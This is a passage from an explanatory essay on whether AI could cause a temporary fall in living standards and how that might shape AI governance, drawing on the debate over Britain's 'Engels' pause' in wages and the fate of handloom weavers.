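# Temporary falls in living standards during rapid technological change, and what they could do to AI governance

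## What a transitional welfare dip is and why it might matter for AI governance

A transitional welfare dip is a fall, or a long stall, in the living standards of a large group of people while a new technology spreads through an economy, followed by recovery for that group or its successors. The best-known case is early industrial Britain, where the economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker rose for decades while real wages barely moved. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, compares that history with the prospects for artificial intelligence (AI). Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, draws the same comparison. Barr (2026) writes in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that the effects of AI are likely to be very good in the long run, but that AI may badly disrupt labor markets and harm some workers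 in the short run.

A temporary fall in living standards could affect AI governance as well as the workers who experience it. People who become worse off vote, strike and sometimes riot, and the governments that have to respond are the same ones that would write and enforce rules for powerful AI systems. People disagree about whether a dip would make those rules weaker or stronger.

### Depth, length, breadth and recovery

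Dips differ in depth (how far living standards fall), length (how long living standards take to recover) and breadth (what share of the population loses). They also differ in who recovers. The people who lost may regain their former living standards, or only their children may. Average living standards can also recover even if the people who lost never do, because new workers start on better pay while the old ones retire poor.

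Nobody living through a fall in living standards can be sure that it is temporary. Barr describes one scenario in which adoption is gradual, unemployment rises somewhat and most workers retrain, and another, which he calls a "jobless boom", in which layoffs soar and much of the population becomes unemployable. The first would be a shallow dip. In the second, the people affected might never recover, in which case the dip would not be transitional. In the early years, the two could look much alike to a voter who has just lost a job.

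Average and median incomes can both rise while a large minority takes a severe loss. Suppose 100 people each start with an income of 100, and a new technology raises the incomes of 80 of them by 5 percent and cuts the incomes of the other 20 by 15 percent. Total income goes from 10,000 to 10,100 (80 × 105 plus 20 × 85), so the average rises by 1 percent. The median, the income of the person in the middle, rises by 5 percent. If the losers' pay then grows by 2 percent a year, they need a little over eight years to get back to 100. At 1 percent a year they need about sixteen, and anyone who was 55 at the start will probably have retired first.

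The result depends on who loses. If the 20 losers had started on 200 each, their combined loss of 600 would have outweighed the winners' gain of 400, and the average would have fallen by about 1.7 percent. AI's effects may be closer to this case, since white-collar work looks more exposed than blue-collar work, as the policy writer Anton Leicht points out in *AI & Jobs* (2025).

In the original version, the winners gain 400 in total and the losers lose 300. A payment of 3.75 from each winner would cover all the losses and still leave each winner 1.25 ahead. Such transfers are one form of compensation, a term that also covers insurance and public services. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2022) writes in *AI Governance* that AI could in principle leave everyone better off if governments deploy it well and compensate the losers. So the depth of a dip depends on policy as well as on the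 technology.

In a stall, unlike an absolute fall, people's pay still buys as much as it did before, but others pull ahead. The harm is partly relative deprivation, the sense of having less than one expected or than others have, and it may still be politically potent. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), the political scientist Andrew Hall expects that voters in an AI boom would be furious at being shut out of it, which is a different mood from fear of a shrinking economy. But being unable to pay the rent is different from having neighbors who got richer, and evidence about one does not settle much about the other.

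A fall in productivity is also different from a fall in welfare. Barr notes that manufacturing firms often lose productivity just after they adopt a new technology and gain more later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. During the dip, a firm may be paying its staff as usual while they learn the new system. In Britain, by contrast, productivity rose while wages stayed flat. In *Too fast to adjust* (2026), the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati models AI adoption with separate measures of market output and welfare, which treat time out of work differently. In the model, shortening the adoption period by 70 percent breaks even in welfare if AI leaves labor productivity 7.2 percent higher at full adoption, but breaking even in market output requires a gain of 12.0 percent.

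### The economic terms

A general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, spreads through most of the economy but needs other changes, which take time, before it brings economic gains. Barr describes such technologies as widely adopted, continually improving and leading to a cascade of further innovations in products, production methods and business structures. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam brought its gains to Britain only after 1830, because the industries that used it early were a small part of the economy. Electricity raised factory output fully only once owners had redesigned their factories, which Barr says took decades.

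Economists look for the gains in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labor, capital or land does not explain. Leaving land aside, the calculation is:

TFP growth = output growth − (labor share × labor growth) − (capital share × capital growth)

If output grows by 3 percent, labor by 1 percent and capital by 3 percent, and workers receive 60 percent of income, then labor contributes 0.6 percentage points of output growth and capital contributes 1.2. The remaining 1.2 points are total factor productivity (TFP) growth. Barr cites an estimate that AI could add between 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, or roughly 3 to 9 percent when compounded. This estimate is for the whole economy and doesn't show who would receive the gain.

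The real wage is pay adjusted for the prices of what workers buy, while the real product wage is pay adjusted for the prices of what the economy produces. The two can diverge. If machines make cloth cheap while bread stays expensive, a weaver's wage buys much more cloth but hardly more bread.

The product wage is useful mainly for working out the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital or land. The labor share equals the real product wage divided by output per worker. Suppose the share starts at 60 percent, output per worker rises by 20 percent and the product wage rises by 5 percent. The share falls to 52.5 percent, although workers may well be better off. A falling labor share is therefore a sign that workers are getting less of the growth, but it doesn't prove that they are getting poorer. The US labor share was at a record low of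 52.9 percent in mid-2026, down from above 65 percent in 1947, according to official figures that Robert Reich quotes in The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026).

Whether the share falls depends largely on two opposing effects, which Kishtainy takes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Displacement happens when machines take over tasks and firms employ fewer workers. Reinstatement happens when the technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines, as it did for telephone operators and software designers. A dip is likely when displacement outpaces reinstatement.

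AI exposure, finally, is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It is not a forecast of job losses, though people often read it as one. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund finding that 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, and that about half of those are at risk of displacement, while in the rest AI would complement the worker. The same paper counts only about 55,000 job separations that employers attributed to AI in 2025. Hall, drawing on the economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla, cautions that a job is a bundle of tasks, and that the more tasks it includes, the harder it is to automate all of them.

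### What careful AI governance means

Dafoe uses "AI governance" for the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI. Careful AI governance, a narrower term, means rules and institutions that test, pace and oversee powerful AI systems in proportion to their risks, and that a country can sustain over years.

Some AI governance already exists. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals from US states, the European Union and industry. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. Many also include a duty to report serious incidents, and New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline for doing so.

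A second kind of rule would require an outside check before a model is released. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes one modeled on aviation safety. Qualified third parties would test the largest models for dangers in cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block a model that failed. Pacing rules go further and limit the speed of development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that people are more likely to keep control of a model if its developers will delay it at signs of trouble, either by choice or because the law requires it.

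Careful governance requires rules that last, which excludes many policies. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire (2026) considers both the near-absence of federal regulation in the United States and a draconian pause in AI development politically unsustainable. Even a strict ban would not count as careful governance if one angry legislature passed it and the next repealed it. Nor would a limit on data centers that a town adopts to keep its electricity cheap, even if it is good energy policy.

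### The worry, and the opposite view

The worry that connects living standards to AI rules consists of three claims:

- Economic claim: AI will lower living standards for many people for years, even if it raises them later.
- Instability claim: a dip of this kind will destabilize politics.
- Governance claim: the resulting politics will make careful AI governance harder.

Amodei is the most prominent person to make the economic claim. He sees a "decent possibility" that AI causes significant and enduring job loss whatever companies and governments do. According to Hall, Amodei has also warned that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years. Barr expects the disruption to be painful but relatively short. McGuire thinks even a short disruption would be enough to cause political trouble, because productivity statistics will not comfort people who lose their livelihoods.

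*AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) gives the fullest account of how instability could arise. Bell and Korinek argue that high inequality gives elites more influence and feeds corruption, populism and discontent. These weaken democracy and make it less able to reduce inequality, which then grows further. They think this loop could speed up sharply after a shock such as mass displacement of workers by AI. In *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, the columnist Adrian Wooldridge (2026) predicts that anti-AI grievance will reshape world politics more than anything else in the coming years. Dafoe, more cautiously, writes that when people fear a technology will displace them, the effects of their resistance range from minor regulatory protections to revolutions. Only part of that range counts as instability, since a governing party losing an election over jobs, for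 example, is an ordinary democratic defeat.

Hall makes the governance claim most directly. He expects a real backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points, a threshold he admits is arbitrary, and the public blames AI. He thinks bad populist policies will then win unless good ones are ready. He foresees bans on AI in particular sectors, a requirement that workers consent to automation, and far heavier taxes on AI than AI companies have proposed. Some of these might be defensible as labor policy, but none would involve testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

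Others hold that discontent would make strict rules easier to pass. The most developed version of this argument is *Automation and its Discontents* (2025), by the philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred. They argue that few people will support a ban on research into advanced AI before they have seen it do harm. Accidents might persuade people, but they may come too late, and companies can explain small ones away as glitches. Mass job loss is harder to dismiss, and it would also bring in labor unions and small businesses, which have members in every country and far more members than the AI safety movement. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), the campaigners Alex McCoy and John Sherman also hold that worries about jobs can build support for AI safety, but they don't share Sterri and Skjelbred's aim of letting automation continue. Reich describes a conference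 in Washington in September 2026 at which the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon demanded a stop to AI because of the threat to both jobs and human survival.

Leicht doubts that this will work, because parties may agree that jobs matter without agreeing that regulating AI is the way to win on the issue. Republicans in particular have reason to resist that conclusion. Transformer reports that he also fears a popular movement would end up abandoning its original focus on extreme risks.

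Sterri and Skjelbred concede that rapid unemployment might produce an authoritarian backlash and so make international cooperation on a ban less likely, which is essentially the governance claim. They also consider the objection that AI could become dangerous before it displaces many workers. They reply that investors will insist on products, so widespread automation should come first. That reply is weaker now that leading US companies withhold their most advanced models from the public for fear of misuse, as McGuire notes.

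The two camps give opposite advice about compensation. If dips endanger careful governance, wage insurance and income support protect it as well as helping the recipients. Sterri and Skjelbred argue instead that workers need to feel the pain before they will mobilize, so measures that soften it might prevent the movement from forming. Which advice is better depends largely on whether a frightened and poorer public would want the sort of rules described above, or only want somebody to stop the losses.

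### Why each claim needs its own evidence

The worry is only as strong as the three claims combined. If, purely for illustration, the economic claim had an even chance of being true, and each of the others had an even chance given the claims before it, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. The claims also don't have to play out in strict sequence. Dafoe observes that people who expect to lose from disruption can mobilize before it happens, so politics could shift before wages fall.

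The economic claim needs evidence about pay, work and health over time. National wage series cover whole classes of people for a century or more, but they cannot show whether an individual weaver in 1810 ever recovered. Studies that follow the same displaced workers for years can show that, though they leave out the consumers who gained from cheaper goods. Models can explore adoption speeds that no economy has yet experienced, but their results depend on assumptions about retraining. Data on AI itself are the most relevant but least mature. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) quotes Goldman Sachs economists, who found in November 2026 that a wave of AI layoffs had yet to arrive.

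None of that bears on whether hardship destabilizes politics. Testing this requires looking at many episodes of hardship, including those without unrest, because a list of revolutions will always include some that followed hardship. Voting studies help with milder cases. Hall cites estimates that a one-point rise in unemployment lowers the vote share of the party in power by about one point. But these estimates come mostly from times when jobs and output fell together, and Hall warns that they may not hold in a boom that destroys jobs.

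The governance claim needs evidence about which AI bills legislators propose, which pass, and which survive. General discontent is a poor proxy because angry citizens can ask for very different things. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, finds that earlier research on automation politics focused on compensation for losses, whereas citizens also have preferences about the pace and direction of technological change. Surveys can measure such preferences. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports that majorities in the 11 countries it discusses favored an independent authority to regulate generative AI, and that support for strict workplace rules was highest when respondents considered job losses that brought firms no extra profit. These results favor the more hopeful view of discontent. However, the respondents, surveyed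 in spring 2024, were reacting to hypothetical job losses, and people who have actually lost a job may have priorities other than an independent authority.

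## Engels' pause: wages, profits and health in industrializing Britain

Robert Allen called the stall in real wages in early industrial Britain "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book on the English working class described industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause* (2009), Allen found that output per worker grew by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker grew by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

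Writers on AI often use the earlier pair of figures as a warning. But economic historians disagree about how large the gap was, who received the money and whether technology was responsible. If population growth or war mainly caused the stall, it would be a poor guide to what AI might do.

### Allen's figures

Allen splits the growth of output per worker into the parts that came from capital per worker, land per worker and total factor productivity (TFP). All figures are in percent a year.

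| Growth | 1760–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 | 1860–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 0.26 | 0.63 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| of which capital | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| of which land | −0.04 | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.16 |
| of which TFP | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Real wage | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 1.61 |

The worst of the pause ran from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by about 21 percent but the real wage did not grow. Wages then began to rise, at first much more slowly than output, but after 1860 they rose faster.

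Owners of capital received the difference. On Allen's figures, labor's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about 50 percent by the middle of the nineteenth, while capital's share rose from 20 percent to over 40. The profit rate (yearly profits divided by the value of the capital stock) rose from near 10 percent to over 20. Allen calculates profits by subtracting wages and rents from national income, so any error in the wage or output series also affects the profit figures. Business records provide some confirmation. Cotton firms earned 9 to 13 percent after depreciation in the decades around 1800, and wool firms, which had about half their capital in credit to customers, earned 12 to 16 percent in the 1850s.

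### How the model produces a pause

Allen explains these trends with a model of the whole economy. Output depends on capital, land and "effective labor", which is the number of workers multiplied by an index of how productive technology makes each worker. An invention that makes every worker 10 percent more productive therefore has the same effect on output as hiring 10 percent more workers. It also makes capital scarcer relative to effective labor, which is how technological progress can hold wages down.

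How much scarce capital holds down wages depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace labor with capital or the reverse. If the elasticity is 1, a common assumption in economics, the shares of income going to labor and capital stay constant. Allen estimates that it was about 0.2 in 1810. At that value, when capital becomes 1 percent scarcer relative to effective labor, its return rises by about 5 percent relative to the pay of a unit of effective labor. Allen gives two reasons for the low figure. Much investment went into housing and infrastructure for growing towns, and each new worker needed a more or less fixed amount of both. Most industries also had little choice of technique. In the 1760s, English weavers used much the same looms as Indian weavers, although English wages were far higher.

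If one leaves out land, wage growth in a model of this kind is roughly:

wage growth = technology growth + (capital share ÷ elasticity) × (capital growth − workforce growth − technology growth)

With a capital share of 30 percent and an elasticity of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.5. If technology makes each worker 1 percent more effective while capital and the workforce stay the same, the wage falls by 0.5 percent (1 − 1.5). If capital also grows by 1 percent, the term in the second bracket is zero and the wage rises by 1 percent.

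For the worst years, the formula gives almost exactly the wage standstill in Allen's table. Allen estimates that technology of this type improved by 1.3 percent a year between 1801 and 1830. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) puts workforce growth at 1.3 percent a year in the same period and capital growth at 1.7 percent. The formula then gives wage growth of 1.3 + 1.5 × (1.7 − 1.3 − 1.3), or about −0.05 percent a year.

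The pause ends because profits pay for investment. Household budgets from the time indicate that workers on average saved nothing, so in the model only owners save. Allen estimates that capitalists saved 19.6 percent of their income and landowners 13.8 percent:

investment as a share of national income = 0.196 × capital share + 0.138 × land share

Investment is 6.7 percent of total income when capital and land each receive 20 percent, and 9.2 percent when capital receives 40 percent and land 10. The shift of income toward capitalists therefore speeds up the growth of capital. Eventually capital grows as fast as effective labor, and wages can rise in line with productivity. Allen dates this point to the middle of the nineteenth century. He notes that Marx was right about the shift of income from workers to capitalists but wrong to expect it to continue.

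### What Allen fitted and what the model reproduced unaided

Allen had too few data points to estimate the model statistically, so he chose its parameters to match the division of income in 1770 and 1860. Between those years, labor's share fell from 68 to 58 percent and land's from 22 to 10 percent, while capital's rose from 10 to 32 percent. These labor shares are higher than the ones he reports elsewhere in the paper, though the fall of ten points is about the same. He then adjusted the rate of technical progress until the model's output matched actual output in each benchmark year. The close match between actual and simulated output is therefore not evidence for the model.

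He used no data on income shares between 1770 and 1860. The model still reproduces the flat wages of the early nineteenth century, the date they began to rise, and the doubling of the profit rate between 1800 and 1840. It also follows the broad trends from 1860 to 1913, a period he did not use to set the income shares, though with larger errors.

This is good evidence about the timing of wage growth but weaker evidence about its size. The average wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per worker. Allen fixed both for 1770 and 1860, which also fixed the total rise in wages between those years. Only the path of wages between the two dates tests the model.

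In Allen's model, the pause required both new technology and a growing population. When he kept productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, the economy did not grow and inequality did not change. When he kept the faster productivity growth but removed population growth, wages rose almost in step with output.

The model does not include wars, bad harvests or the Corn Laws (the tariffs that kept grain expensive until 1846). Allen suggests that these may have been incidental because the model fits without them, but a model can fit well without a factor that had an effect. Other historians, including Joel Mokyr, give more weight to bad weather and to the price of grain during the Napoleonic Wars.

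### A smaller gap and a steady labor share

Crafts repeated the comparison with newer estimates of national output, which Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015. These show output per worker rising 38 percent between 1780 and 1840, instead of 46. Crafts adds that Allen's method, correctly applied, would have given 39. The 12 percent rise in real wages comes from an earlier historian, Charles Feinstein. Allen's own cost-of-living index, which he used for the rest of his analysis, gives 18 percent, or about 21 percent using the five-year averages in Crafts's table. So the gap between output and wage growth is about 20 percentage points, not 34.

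Crafts also disputes that the labor share fell. Allen had to calculate it from real wages, because no good index of output prices existed. Crafts had one, so he could use the real product wage instead. Given the labor share in a base year, the share in any later year is:

labor share = base-year share × (growth factor of the product wage ÷ growth factor of output per worker)

Crafts starts from a labor share of 55.8 percent in 1800. Between 1800 and 1860, the product wage rose from 104.2 to 167.1 (a factor of 1.604) and output per worker rose from 113.8 to 164.1 (a factor of 1.442), with both indexed to 100 in 1770. The labor share in 1860 is therefore 55.8 × 1.604 ÷ 1.442, or about 62.1 percent. Crafts's table has 60.2 percent for 1860, which is also a rise from 1800 but seems to be a slip, since his figures for the other years match this formula.

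The choice of prices makes a large difference. With the same money wages, the formula gives 59.2 percent for 1840 using the product wage but only 51.3 percent using the real wage. Britain's manufactured exports, especially cotton cloth, were rapidly getting cheaper, but workers spent much of their pay on food. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by over 40 percent between 1801 and 1840, so part of the gain from mechanized cloth probably went to customers abroad.

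In Crafts's account, profits rose from 17.2 percent of national income in 1770 to 31.3 percent in 1860, while land rents fell from 21.8 to 8.5 percent. Factory owners therefore gained mainly at the expense of landowners.

Allen had partly anticipated this criticism. He reports that the labor share also fell in current prices, from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. A share in current prices needs no price index, so he and Crafts must also disagree about the size of national income in money terms. Here the later evidence favors Crafts, who cites a 2019 study by Allen himself. That study used contemporary tables of social classes and their incomes and found a labor share of 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846.

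If the labor share was steady, Allen's model loses part of its support, because the falling share was one of the facts he fitted it to. Even so, Crafts finds that real wages rose by only 14 percent from 1770 to 1830. He attributes this mainly to slow growth in output per worker, which rose by just 25 percent over the same period. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 percent of workers even in 1851. Steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870.

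When output grows slowly, a steady labor share is compatible with decades of nearly flat wages, and Crafts's figures show both. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, a 2025 opinion piece from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors rapid innovation, overlooks this when it cites the steady share as a reason to doubt that workers waited fifty years for higher pay.

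### Did wages really stall?

Gregory Clark's estimates are far more optimistic. According to Crafts, they imply that real wages rose by 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, faster than output per worker. Clark and Feinstein have very similar figures for money wages, so almost all of the difference between their real-wage estimates comes from prices, and most of it arises after 1815. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) compare the series from 1815 to 1851 and find that real wages rose by 51 percent in Clark's, 25 percent in Allen's and 21 percent in Feinstein's.

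Bread was one cause of the difference. Clark originally gave bread and flour 18.5 percent of a working family's budget, while Feinstein gave them about 30 percent. Clark's low figure relied partly on a political pamphlet from 1734. Allen calculated the wheat consumption each weight implied and found that Clark's implied much less than the country's supply. Clark later raised the weight to about 30 percent but kept his price series for bread, which Allen also disputes. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen on prices.

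Clark concludes that workers gained more from the industrial revolution than capitalists did. For this to be true, national income must have grown slowly as well, and Clark puts the growth of output per person between 1760 and 1860 at 29 percent, against 73 percent in Crafts's earlier estimates. Allen replies with several arguments:

- Clark's high figure for national income in 1801 assumes a great deal of tax evasion. He infers the evasion from rents on newly let charity property, and when prices are rising, new rents run ahead of the average.
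- Three contemporaries put national income at between £204 million and £243 million around 1801, which fits the standard estimate of £232 million.
- Clark's figures imply that productivity grew only in textiles, but other studies find growth in iron, canals, shipping and farming.
- Even Clark's wage series contains a pause, though a milder one, and the model works almost as well when fitted to it.

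The last reply matters most for how long the pause lasted. Clark, Feinstein and Allen all find that real wages stagnated up to 1815, and they disagree mainly about the next twenty years or so.

Estimates of real wage growth also depend on which workers are counted. Acemoglu and Johnson report a measure by Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda that uses farm wages and allows for migration between counties. It rises by only 8 percent between 1770 and 1833 with Allen's prices, and by 13 percent with Clark's.

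Most long-run estimates of workers' incomes multiply a day's pay by 250 days, whatever the century. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf question this assumption in *Unreal wages?* (2018). They instead collected 6,800 payments to men on yearly contracts and added the estimated value of their board and lodging. In their series, income grew from about 1600 with few interruptions, the largest during the war with France from 1792 to 1802. Crafts calculates that it rose by 35 percent between 1780 and 1840, nearly as much as output per worker.

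Some of this came from more work. By comparing yearly with daily pay, Humphries and Weisdorf infer that the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the industrial revolution. To take hypothetical figures, if a man's yearly income rose by 35 percent while his working year grew from 250 to 300 days, his daily pay would have risen by only 12.5 percent. Whether he was better off would depend on whether he had wanted the extra work, a question Humphries and Weisdorf leave open.

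Their series is also weaker for this period because yearly contracts were becoming rare. By the 1850s, perhaps 16 percent of hired workers had one. Humphries and Weisdorf assume that competition kept other workers' incomes in line with the incomes of those on yearly contracts. They get similar trends when they assume that day laborers earned somewhat more, but the size of that premium is a guess. They too find that the labor share reached a low during early industrialization, at under 60 percent, and then recovered to about 65 percent.

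Crafts kept Feinstein's older money wages for two reasons. Feinstein measured earnings, not just wage rates, so his series can be compared with national income. Crafts also wanted to know whether Allen's findings would hold up with better output data, which required keeping the wages the same. He sees no good reason to prefer Clark's wages or Humphries and Weisdorf's, but he explains this only briefly. Using them would have raised the labor share further, so his choice makes his conclusion harder to reach.

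### Population growth

Perhaps wages stalled simply because there were so many more workers. England had about 6 million people in 1740 and almost 20 million in 1860. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate what this did to wages, using data that begin in 1250. The simplest version of their model is:

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

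Here α measures how much an extra worker lowers the pay of the rest when land is fixed. The Black Death helps to estimate α because plague killed much of the population for reasons unrelated to wages, and wages then rose steeply. In the full model, which includes capital, a 10 percent increase in population lowered wages by about 7 percent before 1760. By 1860 the effect had fallen to about 4.5 percent, because coal and steam had made production less dependent on land.

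Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity grew by 2 percent a decade between 1600 and 1800. With the pre-1760 value of α (0.54), this could offset the effect on wages of population growth of about 3.7 percent a decade. Population actually grew by an average of 10.4 percent a decade from 1740 to 1860. Wages did not fall much because land became less important and productivity growth rose to 5 percent a decade after 1810. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore attribute the pause to population growth, in contrast to the explanation that capital took most of the gains.

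Crafts reaches a similar view from other estimates. Before the industrial revolution, the economy could support population growth of a little under 0.5 percent a year without a fall in wages. Between 1770 and 1820, the population grew by 1.13 percent a year. Under pre-industrial conditions, this faster growth would have cut real wages by about 25 percent by 1820, but they rose by 11.6 percent.

Like the population explanation, Allen's depends on population growth, because the pause disappears from his model when the population stops growing. He emphasizes the new workers' need for houses and equipment rather than land. The two explanations differ more on why wages rose after 1860, even though the British population grew as fast as before. Allen's explanation is that capital had caught up, while Bouscasse and colleagues would point to the smaller role of land.

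The timing of the stall in wages also depends on which wage series is used. Bouscasse and colleagues use Clark's series for unskilled building workers, in which real wages stagnate in the eighteenth century and rise sharply after 1800. In Allen's series, wages stall most completely between 1800 and 1830. Their productivity estimates change little when they substitute Allen's wages, but population growth would then have to explain a stall in different decades.

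### Health in the towns

Wages leave out much of what changed in workers' lives. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and Bradford's grew from 29,000 to 77,000 in the first thirty years of the century. Sewers and clean water did not keep up. Acemoglu and Johnson cite a count of 33 privies for 7,095 people in one part of Manchester, or about 215 people per privy. Cholera, typhoid and tuberculosis spread, and death rates in the textile towns rose from the 1820s. Mokyr thinks urban living conditions may have kept worsening until at least the 1850s, more than a decade after average wages had begun to grow.

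Migration to towns makes even the modest wage gains look doubtful as evidence of better living standards. Clark found that wages were up to 25 percent higher in towns than in the countryside, but that rent and other living costs took most of the difference. A laborer who moved to Manchester for higher pay raised the national average wage, even if he spent the extra on rent and his child died of typhoid.

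But death rates are hard to use as a measure of how the typical person fared, because people were moving to towns. In a hypothetical country where a fifth of the population lives in towns, and 18 people in every thousand die each year in villages and 28 in towns, the national rate is 20. If the village and town rates each fall by one while the urban share doubles, the national rate rises to 21, even though both places have become healthier. Migrants were also mostly young adults, who are less likely to die than infants or old people, so a town's overall death rate could make it look healthier than it was.

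Height is another common measure, because it reflects food and disease in childhood. Most of the British records describe soldiers and prisoners, who were not typical of the population. When civilian jobs paid well, strong and well-fed men had less reason to enlist, so the average recruit could become shorter while the population was growing taller. The army also turned away short men, and changed its minimum height as its need for soldiers changed. The height of a recruit in 1840 also depends largely on conditions in the 1820s. Height records are therefore better for comparing large groups than for dating the start or end of a pause.

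The ITIF piece cites research that finds large gains after 1820 even when health and the environment are included. The source appears to be a 1983 article by Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, who thought that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. None of the later series in this debate shows a rise that large.

### Why the pause ended

Historians broadly agree that real wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s, but they give different reasons. Allen argues that investment caught up with technology. He tested this in a model of the whole economy, but the test depends on a fall in the labor share that newer data do not show. In Bouscasse and colleagues' model, which also covers the whole economy, wages could rise because production came to depend less on land and productivity grew faster.

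Cheaper food helped raise real wages, but mainly later in the century. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, and American grain arrived in large quantities only after 1870, when wages had already been growing for decades. Cheap grain is a better explanation for wage growth from 1860 to 1900, when real wages grew faster than output per worker. Allen accepts that grain imports and emigration raised wages in that period but doesn't think they were decisive.

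Acemoglu and Johnson emphasize the creation of new tasks for workers, which economists call reinstatement. Early textile machines mostly replaced workers, but railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, and factories began to hire more people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical jobs. They think new tasks were not central before the railway age of the 1830s and not widespread until after about 1850. Some new tasks appeared earlier, though. Crafts reports that lower-middle-class families rose from 8.6 percent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846.

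They also argue that workers needed power to claim a share of the gains. Fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote before 1832. The law prevented workers from bargaining collectively, and factory owners in some areas agreed not to hire anyone who had left a rival. Later in the century more men gained the vote, and unions could negotiate over pay and conditions. This explanation does not fit the 1830s and 1840s well, because average wages began to rise while most working men still had no vote. It fits the cotton industry better, where even factory workers saw little increase in real pay between about 1820 and 1850 despite large profits. Bargaining power may explain who shared in growth, and how safe and how long their work was, better than it explains when wages began to rise.

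These explanations are compatible. Investment in railways, for instance, both added capital and created new tasks. But Acemoglu and Johnson make a historical argument and don't estimate how much each cause contributed, so nobody can yet say how much sooner the pause would have ended if workers had been able to vote or form strong unions.

### How long it lasted and how much technology caused

| Source of the estimate | When pay stalled | Main explanation |
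|---|---|---|
| Allen | 1800 to 1830, and behind output until about 1840 | New technology and population growth raised the need for capital |
| Crafts | About 1790 to 1830 | Slow productivity growth and fast population growth |
| Clark | Until the 1810s | Slow growth of the whole economy |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | No long stall in yearly income | Longer working years kept income rising |
| Bouscasse and colleagues | The eighteenth century, until about 1800 | Population growth |

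Real wages seem most likely to have stalled for thirty to forty years, which is most of a working life, because the shorter estimates rely on weaker price indices and the yearly income figures include pay for extra days of work. On Crafts's figures, a man who started work at 20 in 1790 and stopped at 60 in 1830 would have seen the average real wage rise by less than 5 percent.

Technology probably caused less of the stagnation in wages than the phrase "Engels' pause" suggests. In Allen's simulation without faster productivity growth, the economy does not grow at all, so workers would hardly have been better off without the machines. In his account, technology explains why owners gained so much while average wages stood still, but the evidence for a steady labor share casts doubt on part of that. The evidence that population growth held wages down is stronger, since the pause disappears without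 it in Allen's model and Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was the main cause. A country with a stable population would not face this source of pressure on wages, however quickly it adopted AI.

These estimates are all averages, but machines most clearly harmed workers in particular trades. Handloom weavers' real pay, for example, more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

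## What happened to displaced trades and workers

Handloom weavers, who worked at home or in small workshops and kept their own hours, gained at first from mechanization because spinning machines made yarn cheap and raised demand for their work. Then the power loom automated weaving itself. Handloom weavers earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806 and 25 percent less by 1820, according to *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), a summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research from MIT's Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work. The weavers' real pay fell to about a quarter of its peak and then kept falling. Kishtainy writes that in mid-century Manchester, many survived on collapsing wages by working 18 hours a day.

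Handloom weavers' pay collapsed long before their numbers did. In 1820, Britain still had twice as many handloom weavers as cotton factory workers, and the number of weavers did not start to fall until the 1830s. Employment figures alone would have shown little sign of trouble for more than twenty years. These counts cover the trade as a whole, so they don't show how many of the weavers of 1806 left and how many newcomers replaced them.

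Some weavers could have earned more in a factory but disliked the conditions and the loss of independence. Many others could not get factory work, because cotton factories grew too slowly for at least the first two decades of the century. Lancashire, where many weavers lived, had no other booming industry, and repairing power looms created too few jobs. The economist David Ricardo had expected machinery to benefit workers but changed his mind, probably in part because he saw the effects of power looms while serving on a parliamentary committee on poor relief. Acemoglu and Johnson quote a private letter in which he reasoned that if machines could do all the work, nobody would need labor.

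### The hand spinners

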